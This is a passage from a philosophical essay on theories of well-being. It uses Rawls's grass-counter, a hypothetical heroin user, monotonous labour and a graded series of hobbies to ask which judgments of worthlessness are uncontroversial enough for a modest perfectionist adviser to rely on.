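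The three theorists agree less about knowledge. A hedonist will value knowledge that is useful or enjoyable, but a diagnosis of an untreatable disease may bring a patient only fear. A desire theorist will value what the patient wants to know, or would want to know under suitable conditions, but some patients would rather not be told. All three can agree that a good deal of knowledge is good for nearly everyone, but not that knowledge is good as such.

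Achievement poses a different problem, because desire theorists and list theorists can agree that it is good for people and still disagree about which achievements are worth having. Fletcher notes that to achieve something is to succeed in an aim, and he thinks having an aim is a desire or something very like one. A desire theorist therefore has a reason to count almost any achievement as good for the person who wanted it, including a high score in a phone game. The list theorist in *The Elements of Well-Being* counts only significant achievements, and would deny that the high score was worth having.

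### A friendship that brings no pleasure and is unwanted

We can test the argument with a case that lacks both the pleasure and the desire. Suppose a man has a friend from school whose life has gone badly. He worries about his friend, answers his calls in the middle of the night, and would be heartbroken if his friend died. He no longer enjoys any of this, and he wishes he could stop caring.

A hedonist would say that the friendship does him no good and, because it worries him, some harm. A desire theorist would say that it is not good for him because he doesn't want it, unless he would want it after thinking more clearly. He does want his friend to recover, but the recovery, not the friendship, would satisfy that desire. Rice's list theory holds that basic goods benefit people whatever their attitudes towards them. On that theory the friendship still contributes something to the man's life,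 although the worry may well outweigh it.

Fletcher's theory implies the same about this man, but only as long as he still cares about his friend. Friendship consists partly of favourable attitudes such as affection, so a person who has no such attitudes towards someone is not his friend. This doesn't mean that a friendship is good for a person only if he wants to have it. Fletcher gives the example of an ascetic who feels pleasure but wishes he didn't, because he fears it will corrupt his soul. A hedonist still counts that pleasure as good for him. Similarly, the man with the troubled friend feels affection but would rather not feel it.

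Fletcher thinks this is a strength of his list. Many people are drawn to desire theories because they find it alienating to suppose that something could be good for a person who doesn't care about it at all. Every item on his list includes some favourable attitude from the person, so nobody can have one of these goods and be wholly indifferent to it.

If the player no longer cares about her old friends, even a list theorist can't tell her that those friendships are still good for her. He can say she would be better off with friends she did care about. But if such friends would bring her no extra enjoyment, and she would not want them even after careful thought, hedonists and desire theorists would disagree with him.

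In the reverse case, a person has the pleasure without the friends. Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give anyone who plugged into it whatever experiences she liked, including that of having devoted friends. A hedonist can find nothing missing from a sufficiently pleasant life on the machine. A list theorist can explain why it seems to lack something, since, as Fletcher observes in *Objective list theories*, the unplugged life contains friendship and achievement that the plugged-in life lacks.

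### What philosophers and other people accept

Philosophers tend to side with the list theorist. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked hundreds of professional philosophers whether they accepted each of the three theories. *The Folk Theory of Well-Being* (Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, 2024) reports that 13% accepted hedonism, 19% accepted desire satisfaction and 53% accepted an objective list. In answer to another question, 77% said they would not enter the experience machine.

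These figures measure support for theories, not for the claim that friendship or knowledge is good. If the convergence argument is right, many of the hedonists and desire theorists would accept that friendship is good for most people, but the survey cannot show how many. Respondents could accept more than one theory, so the percentages should not be added together.

Bronsteen and colleagues also ran two experiments with people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the first experiment, each of 1,253 participants read one of 27 stories about a man called Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a soccer player. The researchers varied one factor at a time: how happy he was, how far he had the career he wanted, or how successful he became. Participants then rated how well his life went for him, from 1 ("not well at all") to 7 ("very well"). These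 were the average ratings:

| What varied | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 |
| Accomplishment | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 |
| Satisfied desires | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 |

All three factors affected the ratings. Moving from low to high accomplishment raised the average by about 1.3 points, compared with about 2.8 for happiness. This gives some support to the idea that achievement adds something to a life even when happiness and satisfied desires stay the same. But Richard still scored well above the middle of the scale when he accomplished little, which suggests that most participants did not think achievement necessary.

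But the accomplishment stories mix achievement with fame. The successful painter is celebrated around the world, while the unsuccessful one is almost unknown and has to earn his living in other ways. Participants may have been responding to the fame or the money. They may also have assumed that the famous man was happier, although the researchers tried to prevent this by repeatedly saying that he was happy.

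The second experiment, with 1,128 participants, compared happiness with getting what one wants and with success. Characters who were happy but had not got what they wanted received an average rating of 5.57, and those who were happy but unsuccessful received 5.02. Characters who were successful but unhappy received 3.89, and those who had what they wanted but were unhappy received 3.71. Bronsteen and colleagues conclude that ordinary people value all three things but give happiness the most weight. They acknowledge that the happy characters may not have been as happy as the successful ones were successful.

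Friendship may also have affected some of these ratings. In one story, a happy ballet teacher goes bowling with her friends at weekends, while her unhappy counterpart, a famous ballerina in Paris, goes to parties with celebrities she feels pressure to impress. Participants who preferred the teacher's life may have done so partly because of her friends. Neither experiment varied friendship or knowledge on its own.

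An earlier study by Kneer and Haybron, which Bronsteen and colleagues describe, comes closer to testing friendship. Participants read about a man who was cheerful and satisfied only because he did not know that his family and friends despised him. They rated his life before and after learning of the deception, and his state of mind mattered most to their ratings. But they gave more weight to his real circumstances when asked whether he was doing well or had a good life than when asked whether he was happy. A list theorist would predict roughly this result, but might have expected the false friends to matter more.

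In 2021, the Pew Research Center instead asked people in 17 advanced economies an open question about what makes life meaningful. Family was the most common answer in 14 of them. These answers show what came to mind, so someone who talks about her children and her job may still think friends and knowledge are good, and someone who mentions his faith may not think it would be good for everybody.

None of these researchers asked people whether friendship, knowledge or achievement contributes to the good life of most, if not all, people, which is the question that matters most to a modest perfectionist. Researchers could ask this in a survey across several countries and ask those who disagreed why. That survey would measure agreement much more directly, although some people would agree while thinking only of the pleasure that friends bring.

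### Filial piety and the loss of content

A judgment usually has to be broad to win agreement in many countries, which makes it less useful as advice. Mang and Chan's dispute over filial piety, the Confucian virtue of respect and care for one's parents, illustrates this. Chan would let modern states promote Confucian values, provided nobody defends them by citing the authority of Confucianism. An official who wanted to promote filial piety would have to give reasons that people outside the tradition could accept.

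Mang (2017), in *Confucianism, Perfectionism, and Liberal Society*, doubts that such reasons would support anything distinctively Confucian. The official could point out that people in many cultures value mutual respect and parental care. Mang replies that people can reasonably understand these values in many ways, many of which do not lead to Confucian filial piety. If the official uses "filial piety" to mean any reasonable combination of respect and care, more people will accept it, but it will no longer be recognisably Confucian.

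Suppose a man asks whether he should give up a job abroad to look after his widowed father. A traditional Confucian would probably tell him that a son's duty to his father comes before his career. An adviser who relies only on the judgment that "deep personal relations contribute to a good life" can tell the man that his relationship with his father matters, but so do his marriage and his friendships abroad. The man could accept all of this and still not know whether to go home.

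Chan answers with what he calls the participant approach. People from different backgrounds would discuss a Confucian value and revise it until they could see its importance for modern life. They might, for example, keep the idea that children owe something to the parents who raised them and drop the demand for obedience. Mang finds this appealing but thinks it can't justify promoting Confucian values now, because nobody knows what the discussion will produce, and it might even lead people to reject the value.

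Another proposal is to support the values of many traditions, so that none has an advantage. Mang thinks this would probably offend everyone, because conflicting religious and moral beliefs cannot all be true, and people could reasonably complain that the state had no consistent principle.

Mang seems right that filial piety in its traditional form is too controversial for a modest perfectionist. But some judgments fall between "deep personal relations are good" and the full Confucian virtue, such as the judgment that it is usually worthwhile to help look after an elderly parent who was good to you. This is fairly specific and does not depend on Confucianism, and people in many countries might well accept it. A developer would need evidence that they do, and would have to check each such judgment separately.

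Wall would appeal to the tradition to keep the content of such values, but Mang would rather do without that content. Mang still leaves some room for less widely shared reasons, because he thinks civility is important but can sometimes be outweighed. For example, a moderate tobacco tax might be justified even though some smokers object to it, while a very heavy tax that most smokers strongly opposed might not be. By the same reasoning, an adviser might sometimes rely on a more specific and less widely accepted judgment if it would help the user a great deal.

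Knowledge and achievement also lose content when philosophers state them broadly. "Knowledge" includes knowing how many letters there are on this page, so list theorists write "meaningful knowledge" or "knowledge of important matters" instead. They also write "significant achievement", which requires them to say what makes an achievement significant. According to *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hurka argues persuasively that long and difficult achievements are more significant. The player's score is not much of an achievement by that standard, because it rises however well she plays. But a woman who spent ten years mastering an extremely difficult game would clearly meet the standard, and some people would still say that she had achieved nothing worthwhile.

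## Grass-counting and addiction as clear cases of worthlessness

Modest perfectionists cannot tell from a list of goods which pursuits are worthless, so they also need agreed examples of worthlessness. Philosophers' two favourite examples are a man who counts blades of grass and a person addicted to hard drugs. Neither is as clear as it seems. The philosopher who invented the grass-counter concluded that counting grass was good for the man, and most objections to addiction have little to do with whether taking drugs is worthwhile.

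### Rawls's grass-counter

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in geometrically shaped areas such as park squares and trimmed lawns. The man is otherwise intelligent and supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. The example is in section 65 and also appears in the first edition (1971).

Rawls defines a person's good in terms of a rational plan of life. A plan is rational for someone if it fits the principles of rational choice, such as keeping options open when you don't yet know which you will want, and if he would choose it over the other plans that fit them, knowing the relevant facts and having thought carefully about the consequences. Neither condition restricts what a plan can be about. If a man by nature enjoys counting grass and nothing else, and nobody can change this, his rational plan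 will centre on counting. Rawls therefore accepts that "the good for this man is indeed counting blades of grass", or more exactly that his good depends on a plan in which counting has an especially prominent place.

Rawls says we would be surprised to find that such a person existed and would try other explanations first. Perhaps the man is neurotic, came to dislike company early in life, and counts grass to avoid other people. Rawls draws his conclusion only if no such explanation is true.

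Rawls uses the grass-counter only to show that his definition of a person's good does not depend on the Aristotelian Principle, which he had just defended. This psychological principle holds that, other things equal, people enjoy using their developed abilities, and enjoy it more the further they have developed them or the more complex the activity is. Someone who can play both chess and checkers, for example, will generally prefer chess. The principle explains why most people's rational plans include demanding activities. It is false of the grass-counter, who can do difficult mathematics but would rather count, yet Rawls's definition still works for him.

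So Rawls, who came up with the standard example of a worthless life, did not think the life was worthless. He can still explain why few people would admire the man. He points out that familiar human goods, such as friendship, knowledge and making beautiful things, tend to benefit other people as well as those who pursue them, and he thinks this is why we single them out for praise. Counting blades of grass benefits nobody else. On this explanation, we don't admire the man because his counting does nothing for others, which leaves open how well his life goes for him.

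The Aristotelian Principle also helps to explain why the case seems so clear. Most people who imagine counting grass imagine doing it themselves, and they would soon be bored. The judgment that "a life of counting grass would be bad for most, if not all, people" is therefore about as safe as any of its kind. But a hedonist can accept it because people would be bored, and a desire theorist because people would want to do something else. Neither reason applies to Rawls's man, who is not bored and does not want to do anything else.

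### Objectivists and subjectivists on the case

Philosophers who hold an objective account of well-being usually draw the opposite lesson from the example. In *Happiness* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), James Griffin uses it against the theory that well-being is the satisfaction of informed desires. He supposes that the man makes no mistake in logic and knows that his count is useless and interests nobody, but still wants to count. Griffin thinks we would be unlikely to say that satisfying this desire improved the man's life, except by sparing him the tension of frustration. We could restrict the theory to desires that come from a proper appreciation of their object. But Griffin says that the nature of the object then matters much more than the desire, and he thinks we may as well list the things that make a life better.

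This argument works better against desire theories than as a proof that the man's life is worthless. Griffin's list of goods includes enjoyment, and counting is the one thing the man enjoys, so by that list the counting does him some good. Griffin also changes the example slightly by calling the man's aim "crazy" and his desire "obsessive", which suggests the sort of disorder that Rawls had set aside. A reader who pictures an obsessive will agree more readily that something has gone wrong, but that judgment is partly about the obsession.

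*Subjective theories of well-being* (Heathwood 2014) describes another objectivist argument, that we would not want someone we love, such as our own child, to live like the grass-counter. Almost every parent would probably agree, but a parent who imagines this will usually think of a child who could have enjoyed friends and music instead. Parents who learned that their son could enjoy nothing except counting grass might grieve and still be glad that he had grass to count. Parents also want things for their children besides well-being, such as other people's respect.

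Heathwood also describes an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a brain injury leaves an intelligent adult with the mind of a contented infant. Nagel says that most people would think this a severe misfortune for the man himself, although he does not mind his condition. This seems a better example for the objectivist, because agreement about it is probably wide and the man is not suffering. A desire theorist can answer that, before the injury, the man would have strongly wanted not to end up like this. Desire theorists disagree about whether such past desires count. If these desires do count, Nagel's example does not help the objectivist with the grass-counter, who never wanted to live differently.

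Subjectivists hold that something benefits a person only if it connects with a positive attitude of hers, such as liking or wanting it. According to Heathwood, some subjectivists, including Rawls, "bite the bullet" and accept that a life like the grass-counter's can be good for the person living it. He thinks this is easier to accept once we notice that a life can be good for someone without being morally good or showing any excellence. A subjectivist can therefore agree that counting grass is pointless but deny that it makes the grass-counter worse off.

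To avoid this problem, some desire theorists hope that nobody who vividly understood all the alternatives would still want to count grass. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, finds it hard to see why information must always have this effect. He mentions a suspicion that people who expect it to are unknowingly assuming that well-informed people stop wanting things that are not worth having. Anyone who assumes this already believes that some things are good for us independently of desire, and so has given up the desire theory.

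Subjectivists have a counterexample of their own. In Heathwood's story, Henry reads a philosophy book that calls knowledge one of the basic goods of life, so he works through a textbook on insects and learns a vast amount. He finds that he does not care about any of it and never will, and it has no practical use to him. Many people would say Henry has gained nothing. If someone persuaded the grass-counter to give up his lawns for the same textbook, he would gain knowledge but lose his only pleasure, and it is hard to believe this would do him good.

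A middle position, which Heathwood calls a hybrid theory, holds that a person benefits only when she gets something that has value of its own and that she has a positive attitude towards. On this view, neither Henry's knowledge of insects nor the grass-counter's tally benefits him. This may well fit most people's reactions better than either of the purer theories. But it implies that no advice could improve the grass-counter's life unless it changed what he enjoys, because he enjoys nothing that has value of its own.

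Hedonists side with Rawls about this man only because he enjoys counting. If counting made him miserable but he still wanted to do it above all else, a hedonist would say that his life was going badly. So someone can deny that the man is the final authority on his own good without thinking that grass-counting is worthless. Some critics of the view that individuals decide what makes their lives go well do not rely on examples like this one. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) rejects that view for different reasons from those philosophers usually give.

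### The evidence about hard-drug addiction

Addiction is a more useful example for an adviser because real people ask for help with it. Mang's list of addicts' health problems, taken from a guide for clinicians, includes depression, organ damage, mania and schizophrenia. He adds that people who quit are usually unable to reason normally. He gives no figures for how common these problems are, but few people would doubt that hard-drug addiction is dangerous.

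In addition to the novelist who writes better on drugs, Mang accepts as exceptions people who take hard drugs without becoming addicted and addicts who still manage to lead good lives. He expects genuine exceptions to be rare, partly because he doubts that many people who think addiction does them no harm are right. In his later chapter, Mang repeats the medical evidence but leaves out "most, if not all, people" and says simply that hard-drug addiction is seriously harmful, a claim that is too strong by his own earlier argument.

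Moderate perfectionists generally claim not to rank goods, but a critic could object that nobody can condemn addiction without ranking health above the pleasure of drugs. Mang concedes that the state must assume this ranking, but says it need only hold for a large majority of people. That assumption is plausible, and he also applies it to heavy smoking and alcoholism. Many smokers, however, would say that they know the risks and that the pleasure is worth it. An adviser who disagrees with them is claiming more than that health is good.

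Kugelberg points to exceptions, citing several studies in support of the claim that some people can live well-functioning lives on heroin if they have the means to keep using it. He describes the evidence cautiously and does not suggest that such users are common. He uses them to support his example of a hedonist who approves of a life of drug use, and compares her to utilitarians who would prefer Nozick's experience machine to the real world. He thinks people with a wider range of moral views could approve of a life of using less harmful drugs. In a footnote, he suggests that the case may not even need hedonism, and refers readers to Carl Hart's book *Drug Use for Grown-Ups* (2021).

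Kugelberg's functioning user shows that someone can be addicted without most of the effects that Mang lists, so we can ask whether people object to the drug-taking or to its effects. A few such users don't refute Mang, who already allows for exceptions. They also don't show that a life of nothing but drugs could be good on any view but hedonism, because the functioning user lives an otherwise normal life, presumably with work and other people.

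### Monotonous labour

Most people would also agree that the mind-numbing labour in Simon Caney's example, with its monotonous tasks and long hours, is a bad way to live. But a woman who packs boxes for twelve hours a day is probably bored and exhausted, sees little of her family, and would leave if she could afford to. A neutral adviser can mention all of this. Rawls, who did not base his politics on a view of the good life, expected people to lose their vitality and zest when life becomes a tiresome routine, and thought those who design institutions should take this into account.

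Calling the woman's work worthless is also odd. If the boxes contain medicine, other people badly need what she does, and the complaint is that she gives up too much for it and gets too little in return. If she liked packing, worked six hours a day and saw her friends in the evening, few people would call her life impoverished. The grass-counter also repeats one monotonous task for hours, so Caney's description of her work fits his almost perfectly, but unlike her, he enjoys it.

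### Removing the neutral reasons

These examples raise a redundancy problem. If people agree about addiction only for reasons that a neutral adviser could also give, such as ill health, loss of control and the addict's own wish to stop, the further judgment that taking drugs is worthless is redundant. We can test this by imagining an addict, removing the neutral reasons one at a time, and asking whether people would still agree that taking drugs is worthless. Neither Mang nor Kugelberg cites a survey that does this, so the answers given here are predictions.

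Suppose a man called Daniel has taken heroin every day for ten years. He is ill, he cannot stop, and he wishes he could.

We can first remove the ill health from Daniel's case. A clinic now gives him a measured dose each day, which does his body no damage, and he never goes into withdrawal. This removes more of Mang's argument than it seems to, because Mang attributes addicts' alienation from other people to their health and emotional problems. Most people would probably still think Daniel was in a bad way. But he still cannot stop and still wants to, and a neutral adviser can object on both grounds.

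The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a similar case, which Heathwood quotes. Parfit offers to inject you with an addictive drug, so that you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he promises you ample supplies. He thought few people would accept, although a theory that simply adds up satisfied desires implies that they should. Desire theorists can explain the refusal without assuming that people think the injections are worthless. Some count only the desires that a person wants to have. Parfit preferred theories based on what someone wants for her life as a whole. Heathwood suggests counting only desires whose objects really appeal to the person, as opposed to urges that merely make her act.

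These proposals have their own difficulties. Heathwood points out that if only the desires we want to have can benefit us, then people who never reflect on their desires have worthless lives, and so do animals. But any of the three would explain why Daniel's injections do him little good, and none requires a judgment about the worth of taking heroin.

Without the compulsion, Daniel could easily stop tomorrow, but he might carry on out of habit while wishing he did something else with his evenings. He would then be like someone who keeps meaning to watch less television, and people would still agree that he should stop, because he wants to. A perfectionist might complain that we have changed the subject, since it is doubtful that he would still be an addict. But if people were objecting to the compulsion, they were not objecting to a lack of value in the drug-taking. A woman who compulsively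 practised the violin until her fingers bled would need help too, and nobody would conclude that playing the violin is worthless.

In the final version of the case, Daniel has no wish to stop. He is healthy, could give up heroin whenever he liked, and is glad to take it every evening. Whether people still agree depends on the rest of his life. If he has a job he likes and a close family, his evenings are not very different from those of a man who enjoys a few glasses of wine, and many people would see nothing worthless in them. If he does nothing else, like the addict Chan describes as chasing drug pleasures at the expense of all other goods, more people would object. But they would object just as much if he spent the time staring at the ceiling, so their objection would be mainly to what his life lacks, not to the heroin.

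The table sets out which of the three features each case has and what is left for a perfectionist to object to.

| Case | Ill health | Compulsion | Wish to stop | What is left to object to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel at the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | The loss of other goods, if the drug has pushed them out |
| Daniel after all three changes | No | No | No | Little, if he has work and family. If he has neither, the loss of other goods |
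| Caney's labourer | Often | No, though she may need the money | Usually | Work with no variety or skill in it |
| Rawls's grass-counter | No | No | No | A useless count, and no enjoyment of anything else |

Researchers could test these predictions with short stories about Daniel, like those Bronsteen and colleagues used about Richard the painter. There would be eight versions, one for each combination of the three features being present or absent. Participants would say separately whether Daniel was badly off, whether he should stop, and whether what he did with his time was worthwhile. If most participants still said it was not worthwhile in the version with none of the features, perfectionists would have evidence that people's judgments of worth do not depend only on those features.

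### The grass-counter under the same test

The grass-counter has none of these features, which makes him a purer example of worthlessness than any addict, but philosophers disagree about him. Most other people would probably say that he is wasting his life, but some of them would be assuming that he is lonely or ill, or thinking of what his mathematical talent could do for others. Anyone who still calls the counting worthless after setting these thoughts aside may mean only that it has no value apart from the pleasure he gets from it, which Rawls could accept.

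An adviser also has to say something useful to the grass-counter. Rawls says that a person who asks for advice wants to know what we think is rational for him to do, and that we answer by taking up his standpoint, as one climber does when recommending a route to another. From the grass-counter's standpoint, the judgment that counting is worthless does not help much. If he can enjoy nothing else, an adviser who told him to make friends would be recommending a life he would hate. If he could enjoy other things more, a neutral adviser could suggest that he try them.

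In the remaining case, he prefers counting but would enjoy something else exactly as much, such as studying the plants in the lawn. A neutral adviser has no reason to recommend the change, but a perfectionist does, since the man would gain some knowledge and lose no pleasure. A hedonist would have no reason to object. Perfectionism and neutrality therefore do differ, but by less than the grass-counter example makes it seem. The difference also depends on the claim that botanical knowledge is worth having, which the perfectionist could make without calling the counting worthless.

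### Several reasons for one verdict

The best reply to the redundancy problem is that several reasons can support the same verdict. Suppose a shop sacks a man for stealing from the till and always being late. Lateness alone might not have got him sacked, but it was still a fault and one of the shop's reasons. Similarly, if fewer people object to Daniel once he is healthy, free and content, then the worthlessness of taking heroin does not persuade everyone by itself, but it could still be one of the things wrong with an ordinary addict's life.

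A perfectionist can also question whether the test removes only neutral reasons. The value of an activity may depend partly on whether someone chose it. A monk and a prisoner in solitary confinement may both spend a year in silence, but perhaps only the monk's silence has value. If so, making Daniel's drug-taking freely chosen and wanted also makes it more valuable, and people who stop objecting may be responding to that added value.

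Both points seem right, and they show that the test cannot prove that worth plays no part in people's verdict on addiction. But a modest perfectionist acts only on uncontroversial judgments, so it isn't enough for him that worth plays some part. "This addict should get help" is uncontroversial, but a neutral adviser can already tell the addict that. The modest perfectionist can rely on "Taking heroin is a worthless pursuit" only if that judgment is uncontroversial by itself, and it isn't if the predictions about Daniel are correct.

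The perfectionist's reason can still affect what an adviser recommends. Suppose Daniel has his safe supply, no longer wants to stop, and asks whether he ought to think about anything else. If he says he is content, a neutral adviser has little to add. A modest perfectionist can tell him that friendship is good for most people and that he has had very little of it in ten years. She would rely on the judgment that friendship is good and would not need to judge heroin use. She could say much the same to the grass-counter, or to the woman with the phone game, without calling the counting or the game worthless.

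## Where clear cases give way to disputed ones

People who wonder whether they are wasting their time are more likely to be thinking of a game, a collection or a hobby that their family finds odd than of counting blades of grass or using heroin. To see where people stop agreeing about such pursuits, we can start with grass-counting and change one feature at a time until we reach something that nearly everyone respects.

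### From the lawn to the chessboard

Suppose Ruth has a job she likes, sees her friends every weekend, and spends twenty hours a week on one pastime. Her job and friendships stay the same throughout, so nobody can object that the pastime has crowded them out.

At the start, Ruth counts blades of grass alone and enjoys it. She then switches to an idle clicking game, in which she taps the screen to earn points and spends them on upgrades that earn more points automatically. This is slightly more complex, because she has a few decisions to make. Next she starts collecting every kind of bus ticket her city has ever issued. Working through a checklist is no more complex than choosing upgrades, but the collection serves a purpose beyond the activity, because a local historian could use it.

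After the tickets, Ruth takes up speedrunning, finishing a video game as fast as possible. She plays alone, and her times depend on precise movements that take months to learn, so this step adds skill. To keep the purpose fixed, she also notes every fault she finds in the program, which helps people who preserve old games about as much as the tickets helped the historian. Then she joins other speedrunners, who race one another and share their tricks. Next she moves to competitive chess. If chess demands no more of her than speedrunning did, and her new opponents are no better company, it mainly adds a tradition of players who have studied one another's games for centuries. In the last variation, she still plays chess but no longer enjoys it.

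| Ruth's pastime | What changes | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Counting grass | Starting point | Most people call it a waste of time. |
| Idle clicking game | Slightly more complexity | Most people still call it a waste of time, but more of them excuse it as a way to relax. |
| Collecting bus tickets | A purpose beyond the activity | Opinion divides. |
| Speedrunning alone | Skill | Opinion divides, and people who play games themselves are more impressed. |
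| Speedrunning with others | Company | Many people approve, while some still see only a video game. |
| Competitive chess | A shared tradition | Nearly everyone calls it worthwhile. |
| Competitive chess without enjoyment | Loss of enjoyment | Most people still respect chess but doubt that Ruth should go on playing. |

We are guessing at these reactions, and a survey could correct us. The reactions also depend on the order of the steps. People think better of speedrunning when it is done with others, but most would find a club that met to count grass ridiculous. So we can't give each feature a fixed value and add up the values.

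### What the Aristotelian Principle explains

According to Rawls's Aristotelian Principle, people tend to enjoy exercising more complex abilities, which explains why Ruth would probably tire of the clicking game before she tired of speedrunning. Rawls suggests that complex activities please us because they offer variety, surprise and room for ingenuity. They also leave room for personal style, and even chess grandmasters have their own styles.

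He pictures activities as forming chains, in which each activity uses all the skills of the one below it and some further ones. Someone who takes up an activity tends to climb its chain until the strain of learning outweighs the extra enjoyment, or until she needs her time and energy for something else. This is why most of us tie our shoelaces in the ordinary way, while a prisoner with empty days might make the same routine intricate.

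Rawls's Aristotelian Principle concerns what people enjoy and choose, so it doesn't imply that pursuits higher up a chain of increasingly complex activities are worth more. Rawls thinks natural selection may have favoured creatures who like demanding activities, but he adds that such an explanation would not justify this part of our nature. A perfectionist who thinks complexity makes a pursuit better, apart from making it more enjoyable, needs a separate argument.

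The principle also can't rank most of Ruth's pastimes. Chess and speedrunning each require abilities that the other doesn't, so neither stands above the other in a chain. And Rawls supposes that people are ingenious enough to find a chain for almost any activity. Ruth could learn to estimate the number of blades of grass in a lawn from small samples, then compare different ways of sampling, then correct for shade and slope. She would probably enjoy this more than plain counting, but anyone who thought it pointless to know that number would still think so.

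The principle does give an adviser something useful to say. According to Rawls, activities that don't engage our abilities tend to seem dull and give us no sense of competence, and this weakens our self-respect. He adds that we enjoy watching other people's skill, and that their appreciation of ours makes us more confident that what we do is worth doing. If Ruth feels vaguely ashamed of the clicking game, these are reasons to expect she would be happier with something harder, and a neutral adviser could offer them too. But Rawls describes only a tendency, which other factors such as fear of failure can outweigh, so Ruth may be an exception.

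### Wolf on worthwhile projects

In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), the philosopher Susan Wolf addresses worth more directly. She argues that "meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", so a person must love what she does, and it must deserve her love. This fits the last row of the table, where chess is as good as ever but Ruth no longer cares for it. Because Wolf distinguishes meaning from both happiness and morality, she can say that a hobby adds no meaning to someone's life without implying that it makes them unhappy or that they ought to give it up.

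Wolf's examples of doubtful pursuits include smoking pot all day, doing endless crosswords or Sudokus, copying out *War and Peace* by hand, and building one's life around a pet goldfish. Many of these are useless, and many would bore a person of ordinary ability, so she conjectures that useful or challenging activities are better sources of meaning. Elsewhere she contrasts making art and raising a family with collecting a big ball of string. Ruth's tickets are a little more useful than the string, since somebody might consult them.

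For Wolf, the amount of time matters too. A goldfish's comfort or one more copy of Tolstoy's novel may be worth something, but not enough to deserve that much devotion. She sees nothing unreasonable in an occasional Sudoku. Few people would object if Ruth played her clicking game for ten minutes a day. "Clicking games are worthless" is therefore a poor candidate for an uncontroversial judgment, because people who seem to agree with it may only think that twenty hours a week is too much.

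Wolf expects readers to ask who is to say which projects are worthwhile, and she answers, "No one in particular." She doesn't think philosophers or any other group have special expertise. We pick up our first opinions in childhood, and we improve them by defending them to other people, trying more things and learning how people live elsewhere. Anyone can make a mistake. She imagines Bob Dylan's mother thinking he was wasting his time with his guitar, and notes that Tolstoy for a time could see no value in his own books. Large groups can be wrong too, so Wolf doesn't think a community's approval is enough to make something valuable.

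This is a good answer to someone who thinks there can be no truth about worth without an authority, but it is less useful to an adviser who has to decide which judgments are secure now. Wolf admits she has no satisfactory theory of objective value and takes this as a reason to be tentative. She accepts that people can reasonably disagree about cheerleading, ultimate Frisbee and analytic philosophy, and even about whole categories of activity such as aesthetic expression.

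### The presumption for what people have long valued

As a rule of thumb, Wolf expects almost anything that a significant number of people have valued for a long time to be valuable, because when people find something engaging, a feature such as its beauty or difficulty usually explains why. She has doubts about this rule, since large numbers of people race lawn mowers, sit on flagpoles and compete at speed-eating, and she thinks there may be reasonable arguments both for and against spending time on these activities.

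In a comment printed with Wolf's lectures, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt objects to the search for objective value. He describes a student who began riding horses for fun as a child. She later studied the history of horses, made most of her close friends through riding, and chose her university for its riding team. Haidt fears that a successful theory of objective value might imply that her riding is meaningless. Wolf replies that nobody has the authority to declare it meaningless. The student may be able to explain the value of riding to people who doubt it, and she could be right even if she failed to convince them.

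Wolf also argues that an activity can gain value it did not have at first. Throwing a ball through a hoop is not especially valuable, but basketball now gives people a way to develop skill, make friends and share an enthusiasm with their neighbours. She returns to crosswords, one of her examples of a worthless occupation. For many solvers they are a harmless daily ritual, but Will Shortz, the crossword editor of the *New York Times*, designed his own degree in puzzles and made a career of them. Wolf now places crosswords on a continuum, where their value depends on their role in a person's life. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly, another commentator, makes a similar point with the example of a child who has an intellectual disability and learns, with immense effort, to look after a goldfish. Caring for the fish challenges him, makes him proud and brings him into contact with other people, which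 it would not do for most adults.

A pursuit's long popularity may therefore be evidence that it was valuable all along, or it may have helped to make the pursuit valuable. If it is only evidence, Ruth's chess may be no better than her speedrunning, and we are just more confident about chess. If traditions create value, chess has gained value that speedrunning hasn't yet had time to gain. A modest perfectionist doesn't have to settle this, because either way it is safer to judge chess worthwhile than speedrunning.

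The presumption gives no support to new pursuits. When basketball was new, an adviser who relied on a long record would have had no grounds for recommending it. Speedrunning is in a similar position today, although people who do it together already have the skill, friendship and shared enthusiasm that Wolf finds in basketball. An adviser could point to these features directly, but he would then be relying on his own view of what makes a pursuit worthwhile. A short record is also not evidence against a pursuit, and an adviser who forgot this would tend to side with parents like the one Wolf imagines for Dylan.

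Old pursuits that few people still value are harder to judge. For centuries, English schoolboys learned to write Latin verse and alchemists tried to turn lead into gold. Both pursuits took skill and had a long tradition. But people largely gave up alchemy because they learned that its methods could not produce gold, whereas schools dropped Latin verse mainly to make room for other subjects. Most of the old reasons for writing Latin verse therefore still hold, unlike the hope of making gold through alchemy. So applying the presumption also requires checking why people stopped. Even Latin verse may have lost some of its value, since a poet who writes it now will have very few readers.

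The presumption also doesn't help to show that anything is worthless. Centuries of contempt for a pastime would be much weaker evidence about its worth than centuries of devotion, because people who despise a pursuit often haven't tried it, while people who have valued one for a long time usually have.

### No single step crosses the border

There may be no step at which Ruth's pastime becomes worthwhile, because "worthwhile" is vague. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, gives the classic illustration. A million grains of sand, suitably arranged, make a heap. If "heap" has no sharp boundary, taking away one grain never turns a heap into something else, and repeating this reasoning leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap. Philosophers call this a sorites paradox.

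Ruth's series is not quite a sorites series, since it changes a different feature at each step. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* explains, a proper series puts its cases in order along one dimension that decides whether the word applies. But we can build one from the clicking game. Imagine a hundred versions of it. In version 1 the score rises however Ruth plays, and in each later version it depends very slightly more on her timing, until in version 100 it depends on nothing else and the game is as hard as any speedrun. Then someone could argue as follows:

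1. Version 1 is not worth twenty hours a week.
2. If one version is not worth twenty hours a week, neither is the next, because the difference is too small to matter.
3. Therefore version 100 is not worth twenty hours a week.

Many people would accept both premises and reject the conclusion. The argument also works in reverse, so anyone who admires version 100 could use it to defend version 1.

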